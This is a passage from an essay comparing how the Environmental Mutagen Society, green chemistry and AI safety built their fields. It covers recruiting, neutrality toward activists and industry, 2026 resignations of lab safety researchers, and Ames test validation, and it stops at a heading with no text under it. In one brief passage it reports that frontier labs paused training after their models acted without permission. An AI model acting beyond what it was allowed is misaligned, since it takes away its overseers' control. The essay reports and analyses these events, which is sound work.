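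Speakers did not always agree. Neel thought society might have to accept some genetic damage in exchange for its technology, provided it knew how much. Samuel Epstein, a toxicologist and the first secretary of the EMS, argued that the harm to future generations could be incalculably large, so the usual weighing of benefits against harms probably did not apply. These positions would lead to very different laws, but Neel and Epstein both wanted research and testing, and the movement could include both views as long as it asked for nothing more.

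Some of the rhetoric also went further than the evidence. Several leaders suggested that the human mutation rate was rising, but nobody had data to show this. They compared mutagens with thalidomide, the sedative that had caused severe birth defects a few years earlier, although thalidomide harms the developing fetus without causing mutations. Frickel found no one who disputed their more modest claims that workable tests existed, that these tests had identified mutagens in everyday products, and that many people were exposed to them.

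Geneticists responded strongly even though there was little direct evidence of harm to people. Frickel links their response to eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by influencing who has children. Eugenics had been discredited by its racism and by Nazi crimes, but Crow, Neel and Lederberg each hoped to rescue a version of it without the racism. In Frickel's account, protecting the gene pool from chemicals let them express an old worry about genetic decline in the new language of environmentalism. The three men's own writings support this reading of them, but are much weaker evidence about the several hundred people who joined the society, most of whom did not list a genetics department as their address.

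The EMS restricted its subject far more than its membership. The council kept putting off the 1970 proposal to cover more than genetic effects. Frickel calls germ-cell mutation the society's "trump card", because no other environmental health science could claim expertise in it. Toxicologists who joined therefore entered a field in which geneticists set the questions and taught the methods.

### Three appeals to chemists

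The founders of green chemistry wanted every chemist to work differently and had no speciality to protect, so they had to interest people who made drugs, taught undergraduates or ran factories. Howard-Grenville and colleagues studied how the founders did this.

The team interviewed chemists in three rounds. In 2009 and 2010 it asked 22 people, mostly advocates and early adopters, how they had become involved. In 2013 it interviewed four of them again, along with eight newcomers found through a green chemistry summer school, about how they used the twelve principles and why other chemists resisted. For the last round, in 2015, the team searched its database of papers for chemists whose work fitted the principles but who did not call it green chemistry.

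The researchers then coded the transcripts for the reasons advocates gave, the kind of work each reason appealed to, and the conflicts that followed. They checked the results against the editorials and commentaries, and also attended eight conferences and workshops.

A newcomer to green chemistry could begin with one or two of the twelve principles, such as choosing a safer solvent. Advocates described the principles as tools rather than commandments. One person called the strategy "intellectual flypaper" because it offered chemists many places to stick.

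The "normalizing" appeal presented green chemistry as a source of discoveries, like any other good chemistry. It attracted chemists as innovators. One advocate said his lectures to academics contained about two minutes on how bad things were and 58 minutes on the science. Another academic said that giving up the usual solvents had led his group to new reactions and to publication in better journals.

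The "moralizing" appeal presented green chemistry as a responsibility. The appeal worked best when chemists were teaching or speaking for their profession in public. Students who found organic chemistry dull became interested when a laboratory course dealt with pollution, and industrial chemists who were tired of hearing their subject attacked liked having something to be proud of.

With the "pragmatizing" appeal, advocates presented green chemistry as a help with everyday problems. Safer experiments need fewer fume hoods, the ventilated cabinets that remove toxic vapours, so a university can fit more students into a teaching laboratory. One dean found that green chemistry made it easier to raise money to refurbish old laboratories. Companies could save on raw materials and waste disposal.

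These appeals brought in people who then disagreed about what they had joined. Chemists who valued innovation looked down on work that merely solved a practical problem. Some researchers took the field's success in undergraduate teaching as a sign that it lacked intellectual merit. They also complained about trivial papers. One interviewee said the first few reactions in supercritical carbon dioxide, a cleaner solvent, were exciting, but nobody cared about the 57th.

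Chemists who had taken up green chemistry for practical reasons clashed with those who saw it as a moral duty. A manufacturer of the plastic PVC might gladly cut waste but would not welcome being told that PVC itself was the problem. The same conflict could arise within one person. One chemist, who had introduced green chemistry to ease a shortage of teaching space, felt apologetic because his own research still used toxic heavy elements and organic solvents.

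The moral appeal also put off some of the most skilled researchers. They knew how hard it is to make a reaction safer without losing something else, and they disliked hearing colleagues call them irresponsible. One advocate saw that the name implied everyone else was doing "red chemistry". Another chemist found that when a paper was labeled green, critics ignored its novelty and looked for environmental faults, so he sent his less creative work to the green chemistry journals.

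Some advocates wanted to make the definition stricter by measuring environmental benefits, especially through life cycle analysis, which adds up a product's effects from raw material to disposal. Others feared that a single measure would stifle a movement that had grown by meaning different things to different chemists. Greve sides with the second group in *Fertilizing Green Chemistry*, arguing that a movement within an occupation does not need a consistent message, because its members deal with inconsistency in their daily work and will find ways to resolve it.

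Andrew Nelson, who co-wrote the study, gives a similar view in a University of Oregon article. He compares the chemists to people at a festival, some of whom came for the music and others for the food. The mixture caused friction, but he thinks it also helped the field grow quickly.

The interviews are convincing evidence of the friction, since supporters and sceptics describe it in much the same way, but they are less convincing about the growth. The study has no comparison case in which advocates used only one appeal, so we cannot tell how many chemists would have joined anyway. The team's database also includes any paper that applied even one of the twelve principles, even if its authors had never heard of green chemistry. The University of Oregon was also an early centre of the movement, which may have made the team readier to see tension as productive.

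James Clark, who helped set up a green chemistry centre at the University of York, is more disappointed. He told Cambridge Judge Business School's *Greener chemistry* (2017) that academics who took the subject seriously were still a minority, and that "the people closest to you" are the hardest to persuade. Maxim adds that the definition of green chemistry shifts with research funding and with environmental, industrial and agricultural policy. This lets the movement adapt to almost any setting, but it could leave the word "green" with little environmental meaning.

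### Organisers and scientists

The two movements also differed in who led them. Roberts argues that green chemistry divided its leadership between people who organised the movement and people who did its science. Anastas, its undisputed leader, went straight from his doctorate to the EPA, then to the White House science office and the Green Chemistry Institute. He and Warner wrote the principles, but most of the research showing that the principles could work came from scattered groups only loosely attached to the movement.

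Roberts argues that the movement struggled in universities partly because it had begun outside mainstream chemistry, which also made its leadership problems worse. The split may in turn have kept leading academics away, but this is an inference, and they might have avoided any movement that began in a regulatory agency, whoever led it. The 2005 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which Howard-Grenville and colleagues count as an award for green chemistry, also suggests that the field could claim some first-rate science. But the field seems to have lacked leading scientists willing to recruit for it.

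The EMS divided its labour too, since Hollaender was by then mainly an administrator. But its first officers included Meselson and Crow, who ran laboratories that other biologists admired, so a sceptical geneticist could hear the case for the new field from someone whose research they already respected.

### Recruiting machine-learning researchers

The early AI safety community offered career advice that suits people who have yet to choose a speciality, whereas the EMS asked scientists with established jobs to take on an additional concern. A field that recruits people early in their careers can train them as it likes, but it will have fewer members whom the rest of the discipline already trusts.

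All three of green chemistry's appeals have rough counterparts in AI safety, though this comparison is an inference. Defining safety as an area of machine-learning research presents it as normal science. Warnings of catastrophe appeal to conscience. Training a model to give answers that people prefer has practical appeal because it also makes the model more useful to customers.

If AI safety follows the chemists' experience, researchers who respond to different appeals will come to doubt one another. Someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe may wonder whether a colleague at a frontier lab is doing safety research or product development. A researcher who likes the technical problems may be put off by talk of extinction, as some chemists were by talk of irresponsibility.

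The broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini proposed in 2025 would bring in many machine-learning researchers who already study harm from AI. The people most worried about future catastrophes would also lose control over what counts as safety research, which is the kind of control the EMS council refused to give up.

Transformer's 2026 call for "normies" in the AI safety movement also argues for breadth, but in a public coalition. Campaigners can work together while agreeing on little except the need for regulation. Researchers in the same field have to judge one another's papers and job applications, so they need more agreement about what good work is.

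### A broad appeal or a strict definition

The EMS shows that a field can be strict about its subject and still welcome almost anyone who wants to work on it. This approach probably works better when the founders have a skill that others lack but can learn. It works less well for a movement such as green chemistry, because a narrow speciality would leave most chemists free to carry on as before. Broad appeal was therefore hard for green chemistry to avoid, and it is useful to ask how to tell when that appeal has become too broad.

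It is a bad sign when the number of papers in a field keeps rising but specialists find fewer of them worth reading, or when members cannot name any work in their discipline that falls outside the field. It is also a bad sign when good researchers reserve the field's label for their weaker papers, or when the field's definition changes soon after a funder's priorities do.

A definition that is too strict causes different problems. Recruits come from one speciality and already agree with one another. Members spend time arguing about who belongs that they could spend on research, and they hide the parts of their work that don't meet the definition. Outsiders start to call the field a crusade. Other scientists may do the work the field promotes but refuse to use its name.

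Howard-Grenville's team found some scientists who practiced green chemistry without using the label by searching for papers that followed its principles. A field-builder could do the same and ask these scientists why they stay away. If they have never heard of the field, it needs better publicity, but if they know it well and dislike the people in it, more publicity will probably make things worse.

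## Dealing with campaigners and with industry

Some scientists avoid a field because it looks like a political campaign. One scientist told Frickel in 1997 that the EMS was "more a green organization, an environmental advocacy group" than a home for molecular biology. The society's officers had tried hard to avoid this impression, because companies and regulators would ignore data they took for propaganda. The officers therefore had to decide how closely to associate with environmental campaigners and the chemical industry.

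### How the EMS kept out of campaigns

In 1969 the society applied for tax exemption. In its report to the Internal Revenue Service, it described itself as an ordinary scholarly association with meetings, a newsletter and a journal. Frickel points out that this description was idealised, but the exemption came with legal limits on political activity, which made the society's claim to neutrality easier to believe.

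The officers soon had to act on that claim. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental campaign group, wrote to Lederberg, apparently to ask for information about mutagens, and he passed the letter to the society's council. Hollaender, then president, proposed making clear that the EMS would serve "only as a resource facility" and would not help develop an "action program". Five years later he complained of frequent requests from another organisation, Resources for the Future. Frickel found no evidence that the society formed ties with any environmental group during those five years.

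The society was also wary of commercial interests. Its methods committee advised it not to certify laboratories or endorse tests, because doing so could lead to legal trouble or charges of conflict of interest. Members would give their expertise as individuals to anyone who asked. When someone suggested inviting the Association of Analytical Chemists to review the tests' reliability, the society refused, saying the association had no special expertise. Frickel counts this as another example of impartiality. But the refusal also stopped outsiders from judging the geneticists' own tests, and a sceptical company could fairly have objected to that.

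The society's main public service was the Environmental Mutagen Information Center at Oak Ridge, which the geneticist Heinrich Malling ran at first. His staff collected published papers on chemical mutagens, summarised the findings in tables with a common format, and built a computer database that they could search on request. In 1972 they received 222 requests, mostly from researchers but also from city governments, high-school students, freelance writers and the occasional legislator. The centre was short of staff and money, even after federal agencies began to support it, and Frickel doubts that it answered everyone. It charged no fees, even to companies, so in principle a campaign group could get the same information as a chemical manufacturer. The group could then use it in a press release, and the society would not have to defend what the group said.

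The officers pursued their own policy aims through expert committees. In 1972 they set up a committee to work on extending the Delaney Clause, a US law against food additives that cause cancer, to chemicals that cause mutations or birth defects. Another committee took up worker protection in 1975. Others reviewed the evidence on suspect substances such as caffeine, mercury and the sweetener cyclamate. A committee of seventeen examined the available tests and the methods for monitoring human populations, then recommended research and regulation. In its 1975 report in *Science*, the committee argued that it was crucial to identify mutagens before they could damage the population at large.

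These aims were as political as those of many campaign groups. But the committees reviewed evidence and could publish it where other specialists could object, so officials could treat their recommendations as scientific advice. Frickel thinks that for a few years these researchers were doing science and politics as a single activity, and that their public neutrality made this possible.

Neutrality also had drawbacks. Under its own rules the society could not run a joint campaign or tell worried citizens which laboratory to trust, and it had no control over how others used its data. Individual members could act without its approval. Samuel Epstein, its first secretary, wrote *The Politics of Cancer* (1978), in which he accused companies of suppressing evidence and the government of neglecting prevention. Marvin Legator, who as treasurer had asked drug companies for money, later helped to edit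 *The Health Detective's Handbook* (1985), a guide for residents who wanted to investigate environmental hazards and confront powerful institutions themselves. Both books came out after the field was well established, so they are poor evidence of how much open confrontation would have harmed the field in 1969.

In 1972 a representative of the EMS's Japanese sister society told the EMS council that politics had been a major problem in the Japanese society's development, because left-wing parties were using environmental issues to attack the government. The EMS, by contrast, was gaining firmer funding at the time. Frickel cautiously suggests that the Japanese society may have suffered because it failed to keep its distance from environmental politics.

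A single remark at a meeting is not evidence for much more than that. The parties might have taken up the issue whatever the scientists did, especially in Japan, where mercury from a chemical plant had poisoned people in Minamata. The Japanese society also survived. Its troubles show that a link with party politics can hamper a young scientific society, but they do not show that neutrality made the American society grow.

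### Why the geneticists invited companies in

The EMS kept its distance from environmental groups but welcomed scientists from industry, who made up 44 of its first 276 members. Hollaender and Legator wrote to companies for money and raised about $6,000 for the 1971 meeting. Frickel lists 14 corporate donors, including Pfizer, Dow and Procter & Gamble, none of which gave more than $500. Together they gave more than the society's 452 members of June 1970 would have paid in a year's dues. The society therefore relied on industry money for its meetings, but losing any one donor would have done little damage.

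Industry's influence grew. None of the leaders in 1970 came from a chemical or drug company, but in 1974 the members elected two scientists from for-profit firms to executive office. By 1976 more industry scientists were also serving on the editorial boards of the field's journals.

Hollaender reasoned that companies would resist stricter regulation less if they had taken part from the beginning. In 1982 he recalled that some academics had complained about industry's presence, though Frickel found little sign of a prolonged conflict in the society's archives. Those archives may underrepresent the views of people who disliked the society enough to stay away.

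The companies had their own reasons to take part. A short test for mutations cost far less than a test for cancer, and a firm would rather discover that a compound was harmful before paying for full development. As regulation tightened, firms also had an interest in how the new tests worked. This gave them reason to support good tests, but could also have given them reason to prefer tests that found fewer problems.

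The passage of the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 is consistent with Hollaender's strategy having worked, but it does not show that the companies would have fought harder if he had left them out.

### Green chemistry and the proposal to phase out chlorine

Green chemists needed companies even more than the geneticists did. A geneticist could show that a product was hazardous without the manufacturer's help, but a chemist who invented a safer process needed a company to adopt it. This made it awkward for green chemists to support campaigns against whole classes of industrial products.

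Chlorine was a case of this kind. In 1992 the International Joint Commission, which advises the United States and Canada on the waters they share, recommended phasing out chlorine as an industrial raw material, used to make PVC and many solvents and pesticides. A chemist can replace a chlorinated solvent in one process, but chemistry alone cannot settle whether a country should give up chlorine compounds. Roberts considers the phase-out in assessing the green chemistry movement, and concludes that the movement had not achieved its goals by 2005. Roberts's broader criticism is that green chemists treated sustainability as a technical problem and set aside the politics.

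Anastas and his colleague Rebecca Lankey had defended that choice. They accepted that sustainability might involve values and social relations. But they argued that while others tried to change the behaviour of six billion people, the few people with scientific training had a responsibility to make existing behaviour less harmful. They also thought it unrealistic to tell poor countries that they could not raise their standard of living.

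Roberts connects this argument with the well-known formula I = P × A × T, in which environmental impact (I) equals population (P) times affluence (A, consumption per person) times technology (T, the damage done per unit of consumption). If population grows by a quarter and consumption per person doubles, the damage per unit must fall to 40% of its earlier level to keep impact the same (1.25 × 2 × 0.4 = 1). Chemists can work on lowering T without asking anyone to consume less.

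The environmental scientist Donella Meadows objected that the formula leaves out economic and political power, and Roberts agrees. Anastas and Lankey are right that chemists can reduce the damage per unit of consumption, but they do not explain why companies would adopt a safer design that costs them money.

The movement grew closer to industry in 2004, when the Green Chemistry Institute became part of the American Chemical Society. According to Roberts, the move gave the institute access to money, members, lobbying power and contacts in industry. Roberts also warns that green chemistry's uncertain place within chemistry makes it easier for others to take over the movement for their own purposes. Supporters can reply that a factory becomes cleaner only when its owner agrees, and that savings on materials and waste have persuaded some owners. This reply works well for changes that save money,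 but not for a hazardous product that is profitable, as chlorine was.

### Safety researchers inside frontier labs

AI safety has much closer ties to industry than genetic toxicology or green chemistry had, because frontier labs employ many of its researchers. The EMS would have been in a similar position if many of its leading members had worked for Dow and owned shares in it. In autumn 2026, several researchers publicly debated whether this arrangement was defensible.

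Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He said that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as careful.

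Coxon was not a famous scientist, but he gave up shares he would have received two months later, and his post drew more than 115 million views, according to Antonin (2026) in *Good people refuse to do bad things*. Public attention to AI risk then surged, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that calls for a slowdown from the heads of frontier labs also contributed.

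Two senior colleagues backed Coxon without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had already signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

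David Robinson left OpenAI in October after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he acknowledged that his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but said rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted labs to copy nuclear power stations, which use layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

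OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also said that it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). These measures address some of Robinson's technical concerns, but not his complaint that the company relies on finding problems and then fixing them, which he thinks guarantees periodic failures.

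### The arguments for leaving and for staying

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He addressed the researchers he had trained and admitted that he had himself ignored warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. Bengio (2026) argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model.

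Bengio also had people to recruit for LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. The Canadian and German governments had just committed more than $200 million to its work. This gives him an interest in the outcome, though it means he was offering an alternative as well as criticism.

Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team a few weeks earlier for a different reason. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that governments will not find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to report accidents and near-misses and submit to outside assessment. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems.

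Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that as labs hire professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. A researcher who considers only what they could do at a lab may overlook this loss, because it becomes large only when many people leave.

Bengio concedes that lab employees have far more information and resources than anyone outside, which is the most practical argument for staying. A geneticist could buy a suspect chemical and test it, but nobody can examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer allows it. Staff who stay also argue that a careful company can develop cheap safety measures for its rivals to adopt, and that less careful companies would have a better chance of winning if it dropped out.

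Benton reports that many of his former colleagues feel trapped by a similar argument about themselves, that less conscientious people will take their places if they leave. The argument is strongest for someone who leaves alone. If many experienced researchers left together, a company might struggle to replace them and could slow down. But if only the most worried people answered Bengio's call, the colleagues who stayed would be less likely to object to a dangerous decision.

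Events in 2026 offer some support for staying. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission, and OpenAI shelved a new version of its Astra model after it failed the company's safety tests. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, described elite researchers pressing for change within both companies. But a company can reverse its decisions. The Straits Times reported in *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control its models' risks. Transformer welcomed the decision on Astra but objected that OpenAI should not be the one to make it.

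Financial interests can affect how credible insiders seem. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced in November 2025 that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. He spoke only for himself, but he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. In the comments on the forum LessWrong, one reader wanted him to refuse shares in Anthropic to avoid a visible conflict of interest. Someone replied that a warning can be more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests.

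Both points are sound, and they suggest that we should treat warnings and reassurances differently. Any shares Hubinger holds in his employer make him more believable when he says that the company has no plan for superintelligence, but they would make him less believable if he said that it had the problem under control.

### Whether to build a popular movement

People outside the labs disagree about whom to persuade. Some speak to governments as scientists. In October 2026, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator and for disclosure of AI security breaches (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Others want to organise the public.

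Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, thinks a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (Leicht, 2025) describes several motives among people who want one. Some believe the public already cares about AI safety and needs a way to express it, while others think the public ought to care and needs teaching. Others have concluded that quiet work with officials has failed against industry lobbying. They all want voters whom politicians would have to take seriously.

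Leicht replies that a mass movement needs a simple demand that stays the same for years, whereas useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by the time he wrote. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits if the figures justify it, but nobody can measure a reduction in the risk of extinction that way. He expects that people worried about jobs, the environment or big technology companies would soon take over a mass movement on AI.

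Leicht also fears that organisers would discredit support that already exists. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. Leicht thinks they did so partly because opposition to the moratorium looked spontaneous. If donors interested in AI safety had organised that opposition, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. One vote is not enough to establish this, but the concern is plausible because he reports that officials were already watching where the field's money went.

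The 2026 polls support his claim that the public did not need much persuading. They also give less reason to fear, as he did, that politicians would dismiss public concern as the work of a few donors, because majorities in both parties now think AI is developing too fast. That many concerned people will find leaders whether or not safety researchers provide them, and the advocates can reasonably ask who those leaders will be.

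The geneticists' experience supports keeping scientific and campaigning organisations separate, but it is a poor argument against popular movements in general. The geneticists avoided environmental groups but benefited from the environmental movement's success. One scientist told Frickel that they had put "environmental" in the society's name because it was "one of those trendy words". They could leave campaigning to others because others were already doing it.

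Leicht accepts that radical activists can help moderates when the public can tell the two apart. He doubts that AI safety could keep them distinct, because the same donors might fund both. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, gives a reason to think it could. Coefficient Giving, by far the field's largest funder, has never directly funded campaigns for a pause in AI development. Douglas sees this as a sign of imbalance, because he thinks the field has put too much effort into winning frontier labs' trust and too little into holding them to account. But the same fact also means that campaigners can operate without the money that supports most of the researchers.

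Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for people with a specific stake, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder to take over and less likely to embarrass researchers. But they may never ask for the measures that matter most to people who fear losing control of AI.

### Working inside, outside or on both sides

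A job at an AI company makes most sense for someone whose work can't be done elsewhere, such as testing a model before release or changing how the company trains it. It makes less sense for someone who mainly wants stricter laws, since their employer has a stake in those laws. Anyone who takes such a job could write down beforehand what would make them leave and give the list to a friend outside the company, because people adjust to their surroundings. Bengio's account of his own reasoning suggests that even eminent scientists may not notice when they do.

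Outsiders can criticise whom they like and advise a regulator without arousing suspicion, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date. Someone who left a lab a year ago may unknowingly describe systems that the company no longer uses.

A field can also divide the work between organisations. The geneticists did this to some extent. Their society stayed neutral and supplied data, individual members confronted industry, and environmental groups campaigned on their own. This arrangement needs separate budgets and spokespeople, and a source of facts that all sides accept. METR could become such a source for AI, but it depends on companies more than the information centre at Oak Ridge did, because an evaluator needs access to the models, whereas Malling's staff could work from published papers.

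Nobody plans this division in AI safety. Douglas thinks people sort themselves according to local incentives, which mostly favour working with the labs. He has heard of people who join safety fellowships mainly as a quick route to a lab job, and he sees junior researchers holding back from criticising labs. His evidence is largely personal impression, but a funder could check it by asking former fellows where they went and what they decided not to publish.

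Capture is easier to see in what people stop doing than in what they say. Researchers at a lab may keep criticising its rivals but say nothing about their own employer. The company may keep funding safety work that improves its products but drop work that would delay them. In a scientific society, the warning sign would be companies starting to decide which tests count. A change of opinion is not enough to show capture. Bruce Ames, who devised the best-known test for mutagens, later came to think that people worried too much about traces of synthetic chemicals, and a scientist can reach that view honestly.

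Critics may also have lost access if evaluators receive models too late to affect a launch, or if officials stop asking critics for advice. Another sign is that critics begin to rely on leaks and on people who have recently resigned. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak. A company may have good reasons to punish leaks, so the dismissals alone prove little. It would be more worrying if outsiders had no other way to learn what those researchers knew.

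## Building a test and checking that it predicts harm

The EMS could be useful without campaigning if it had reliable data to offer, but around 1970 scientists had no practical way to produce much of it. To find out whether a chemical caused cancer, they dosed rats or mice for two years and counted the tumours, which cost about $150,000 per chemical. The Distillations podcast episode *The Ames Test* (2024) puts the cost as high as $250,000. The National Cancer Institute was testing about 500 chemicals in 1974, when some 60,000 were on the market. At 500 every two years, testing them all would have taken 240 years.

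Tests for inherited damage took even more animals. At Oak Ridge, William and Liane Russell had developed a sensitive mouse test for mutations, but it required thousands of mice.

Bruce Ames, a biochemist who later moved to the University of California, Berkeley, began looking for a quicker method in 1964, after he read the ingredients of potato chips and wondered whether any caused mutations. The test he introduced in the early 1970s took two days. Commercial laboratories soon offered it for about $200, when a rodent study cost more than 700 times as much.

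### How the Ames test works

The Ames test uses strains of the bacterium *Salmonella* that cannot make histidine, an amino acid they need to grow. Each strain has a mutation in one of the genes for making histidine. A further mutation in the right place can repair the fault, and the test counts how often this happens.

A technician mixes the bacteria with the chemical and an extract of rat liver. The extract supplies liver enzymes that bacteria lack and that turn some harmless substances into mutagens. Laboratories normally run the test with and without the extract to see whether the chemical itself or one of its breakdown products causes the mutations.

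The technician then spreads the mixture on a plate that contains only a trace of histidine and incubates it. Most of the bacteria stop growing when the histidine runs out. Any that can now make their own keep dividing until they form a visible colony, so each colony represents one mutation.

A few bacteria recover the ability by chance, so the technician also prepares a control plate without the chemical. If the control plate has 30 colonies and the treated plate has 200, the chemical is a mutagen. If the treated plate has 32, the difference is probably due to chance.

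A single strain would miss many mutagens, because a chemical that swaps one letter of DNA for another may not repair a gene that is missing a letter. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* describes the usual solution, which is to use a set of strains with different kinds of faults. Many of these strains also have leaky cell walls, which let in more of the chemical, and are less able to repair their DNA.

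Ames used tests on bacteria to predict whether chemicals could cause cancer in humans. According to Distillations, he assumed that a chemical that does not cause mutations is unlikely to cause cancer, and that a microbe is a suitable substitute for a human cell.

### Rival tests and free bacteria

Ames had many competitors. Frickel reports that scientists developed dozens of tests for chemical mutagens, and eventually hundreds. Legator at the FDA and Malling at Oak Ridge worked on other tests with microbes. Some groups used flies, silkworms or live mice, and others used cultured cells from mice, hamsters or people.

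The quickest tests were the least like a human body. Bacteria do not package their DNA as human cells do, so they are a poor guide to the broken and rearranged chromosomes that some chemicals cause. Cultured mammalian cells can show this damage, but they grow more slowly and cost more to keep. They also cannot show whether a living animal would excrete the chemical before it reached the eggs or sperm. The Russells' mouse test was the least practical, but it came closest to answering the geneticists' original question about inherited damage.

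Venitt (1980), in *The use of bacterial mutagenicity tests in carcinogenicity studies*, argued that bacterial tests were the most sensitive, reliable, rapid and widely applicable way to detect DNA damage. This is a narrower claim than saying that the results apply to people, but it mattered more to a laboratory with thousands of chemicals to sort.

Ames did not patent the test, and he sent his bacteria to anyone who asked, including tobacco companies. He had been sharing early versions since the late 1960s. Errol Zeiger, who joined Legator's unit at the FDA in July 1969, remembers receiving them on his first day. Seventy-five industrial and drug companies were using the test by 1976, and scientists had published results for more than a thousand chemicals by 1981.

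Ownership also affected which of the rival tests survived. In the mid-1970s, a committee of federal scientists choosing tests to validate rejected a human-cell test because it was patented. The committee thought the government should not support such a test when equally promising ones were free to use. It set aside a hamster-cell test partly because one of its members had developed it. It chose a mouse-cell test that few laboratories had yet adopted, and being chosen gave that test a large advantage.

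The environmental mutagen societies later set up an international commission, and one of its committees examined ten of the available tests. The committee considered only the Ames test fully established, partly because so many people had published data from it. Free distribution had made the test easier to validate, but not necessarily better. Ames kept adjusting his strains for a few years, but regulators needed comparable results, so the strains and the procedure became fixed, which made the test harder to improve.

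### Repeatability and prediction

Validating a test means checking whether it gives the same result each time and whether it predicts the harm it is meant to predict. A test can pass the first check and fail the second, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos too high.

To check repeatability, organisers send coded samples of the same chemical to several laboratories and compare the results. The Ames test has generally done well, with some exceptions. *Direct Comparison of the Lowest Effect Concentrations of Mutagenic Reference Substances* found that two versions of the test agreed on 19 of 21 chemicals. In *The bacterial mutation test. Six tests for carcinogenicity*, toxicologists at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) listed some of their results that differed from those of other laboratories. Hexamethylphosphoramide, for example, caused mutations in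 two of their bacterial strains, but another laboratory had found none in four strains.

Prediction is harder to check, because scientists need chemicals whose effects they already know. In the 1970s they knew of fewer than two dozen that caused cancer in people, and most of the evidence came from heavily exposed workers, such as those in dye factories. They had to use cancer in laboratory animals as the benchmark instead. Their studies measured how well tests on bacteria predict tumours in rats and mice, but did not check whether those tumours predict cancer in people.

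### The first results

In 1975 Ames and his laboratory colleagues published an early validation study, which covered 300 compounds, according to *The Salmonella Mutagenicity Assay*. The study included results from other laboratories in the United States and Japan, and some of the American scientists were angry that Ames had not named them as authors. It found that 90% of the chemicals that caused mutations in the bacteria also caused cancer in rodents, and that 89% of the known animal carcinogens caused mutations in the bacteria.

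ICI then compared six quick tests under stricter conditions. In *An evaluation of 6 short-term tests for detecting organic chemical carcinogens*, Purchase, Longstaff and colleagues (1978) selected 120 chemicals and classed 58 as carcinogens and 62 as non-carcinogens, relying mostly on published animal studies. They coded the samples so that nobody running a test knew which was which. They ran each test once and kept the results even when they were wrong. The Ames test missed vinyl chloride, for example, although the same laboratory reliably got a positive result when it exposed the bacteria to it as a gas.

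| Test | What it detects | Carcinogens identified | Non-carcinogens identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames test | Mutations in bacteria | 53 of 58 | 58 of 62 |
| Cell transformation | Mammalian cells forming colonies in a soft gel | 53 of 58 | 60 of 62 |
| Degranulation | Particles lost from membranes of rat-liver cells | 41 of 58 | 44 of 62 |
| Sebaceous glands | Loss of oil glands in mouse skin | 39 of 58 | 39 of 61 |
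| Tetrazolium | Colour change in a dye on mouse skin | 23 of 58 | 44 of 60 |
| Implant | Tissue reaction under mouse skin | 19 of 51 | 56 of 59 |

The first two tests did better together than either did alone. Adding the other four caught more carcinogens but produced so many false alarms that overall accuracy fell.

Two of the ICI team, John Ashby and J. A. Styles, criticised the Ames test in a letter to *Nature* the same year. They argued that it could not show how potent a carcinogen was, and that the enzymes in the liver extract varied too much for anyone to treat the colony counts as measurements. They thought the test more suitable as an early warning than as a final verdict. Ashby and Styles were developing the rival cell transformation test, which had narrowly come first in their own laboratory's comparison. But their objection about potency was sound, since a positive result does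 not distinguish a chemical that is dangerous in traces from one dangerous only in large amounts.

The choice of chemicals probably made the Ames test look better than it was. Of ICI's 58 carcinogens, 49 belonged to three chemical families whose members typically damage DNA, either directly or after the liver has altered them, so a test for mutations should detect them. The test also detected eight of the nine carcinogens outside these families, but nine is a small sample. The chemicals that the National Cancer Institute had chosen for its own comparison, some of which were included in the 1975 paper, covered similar families.

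### How many alarms would be false

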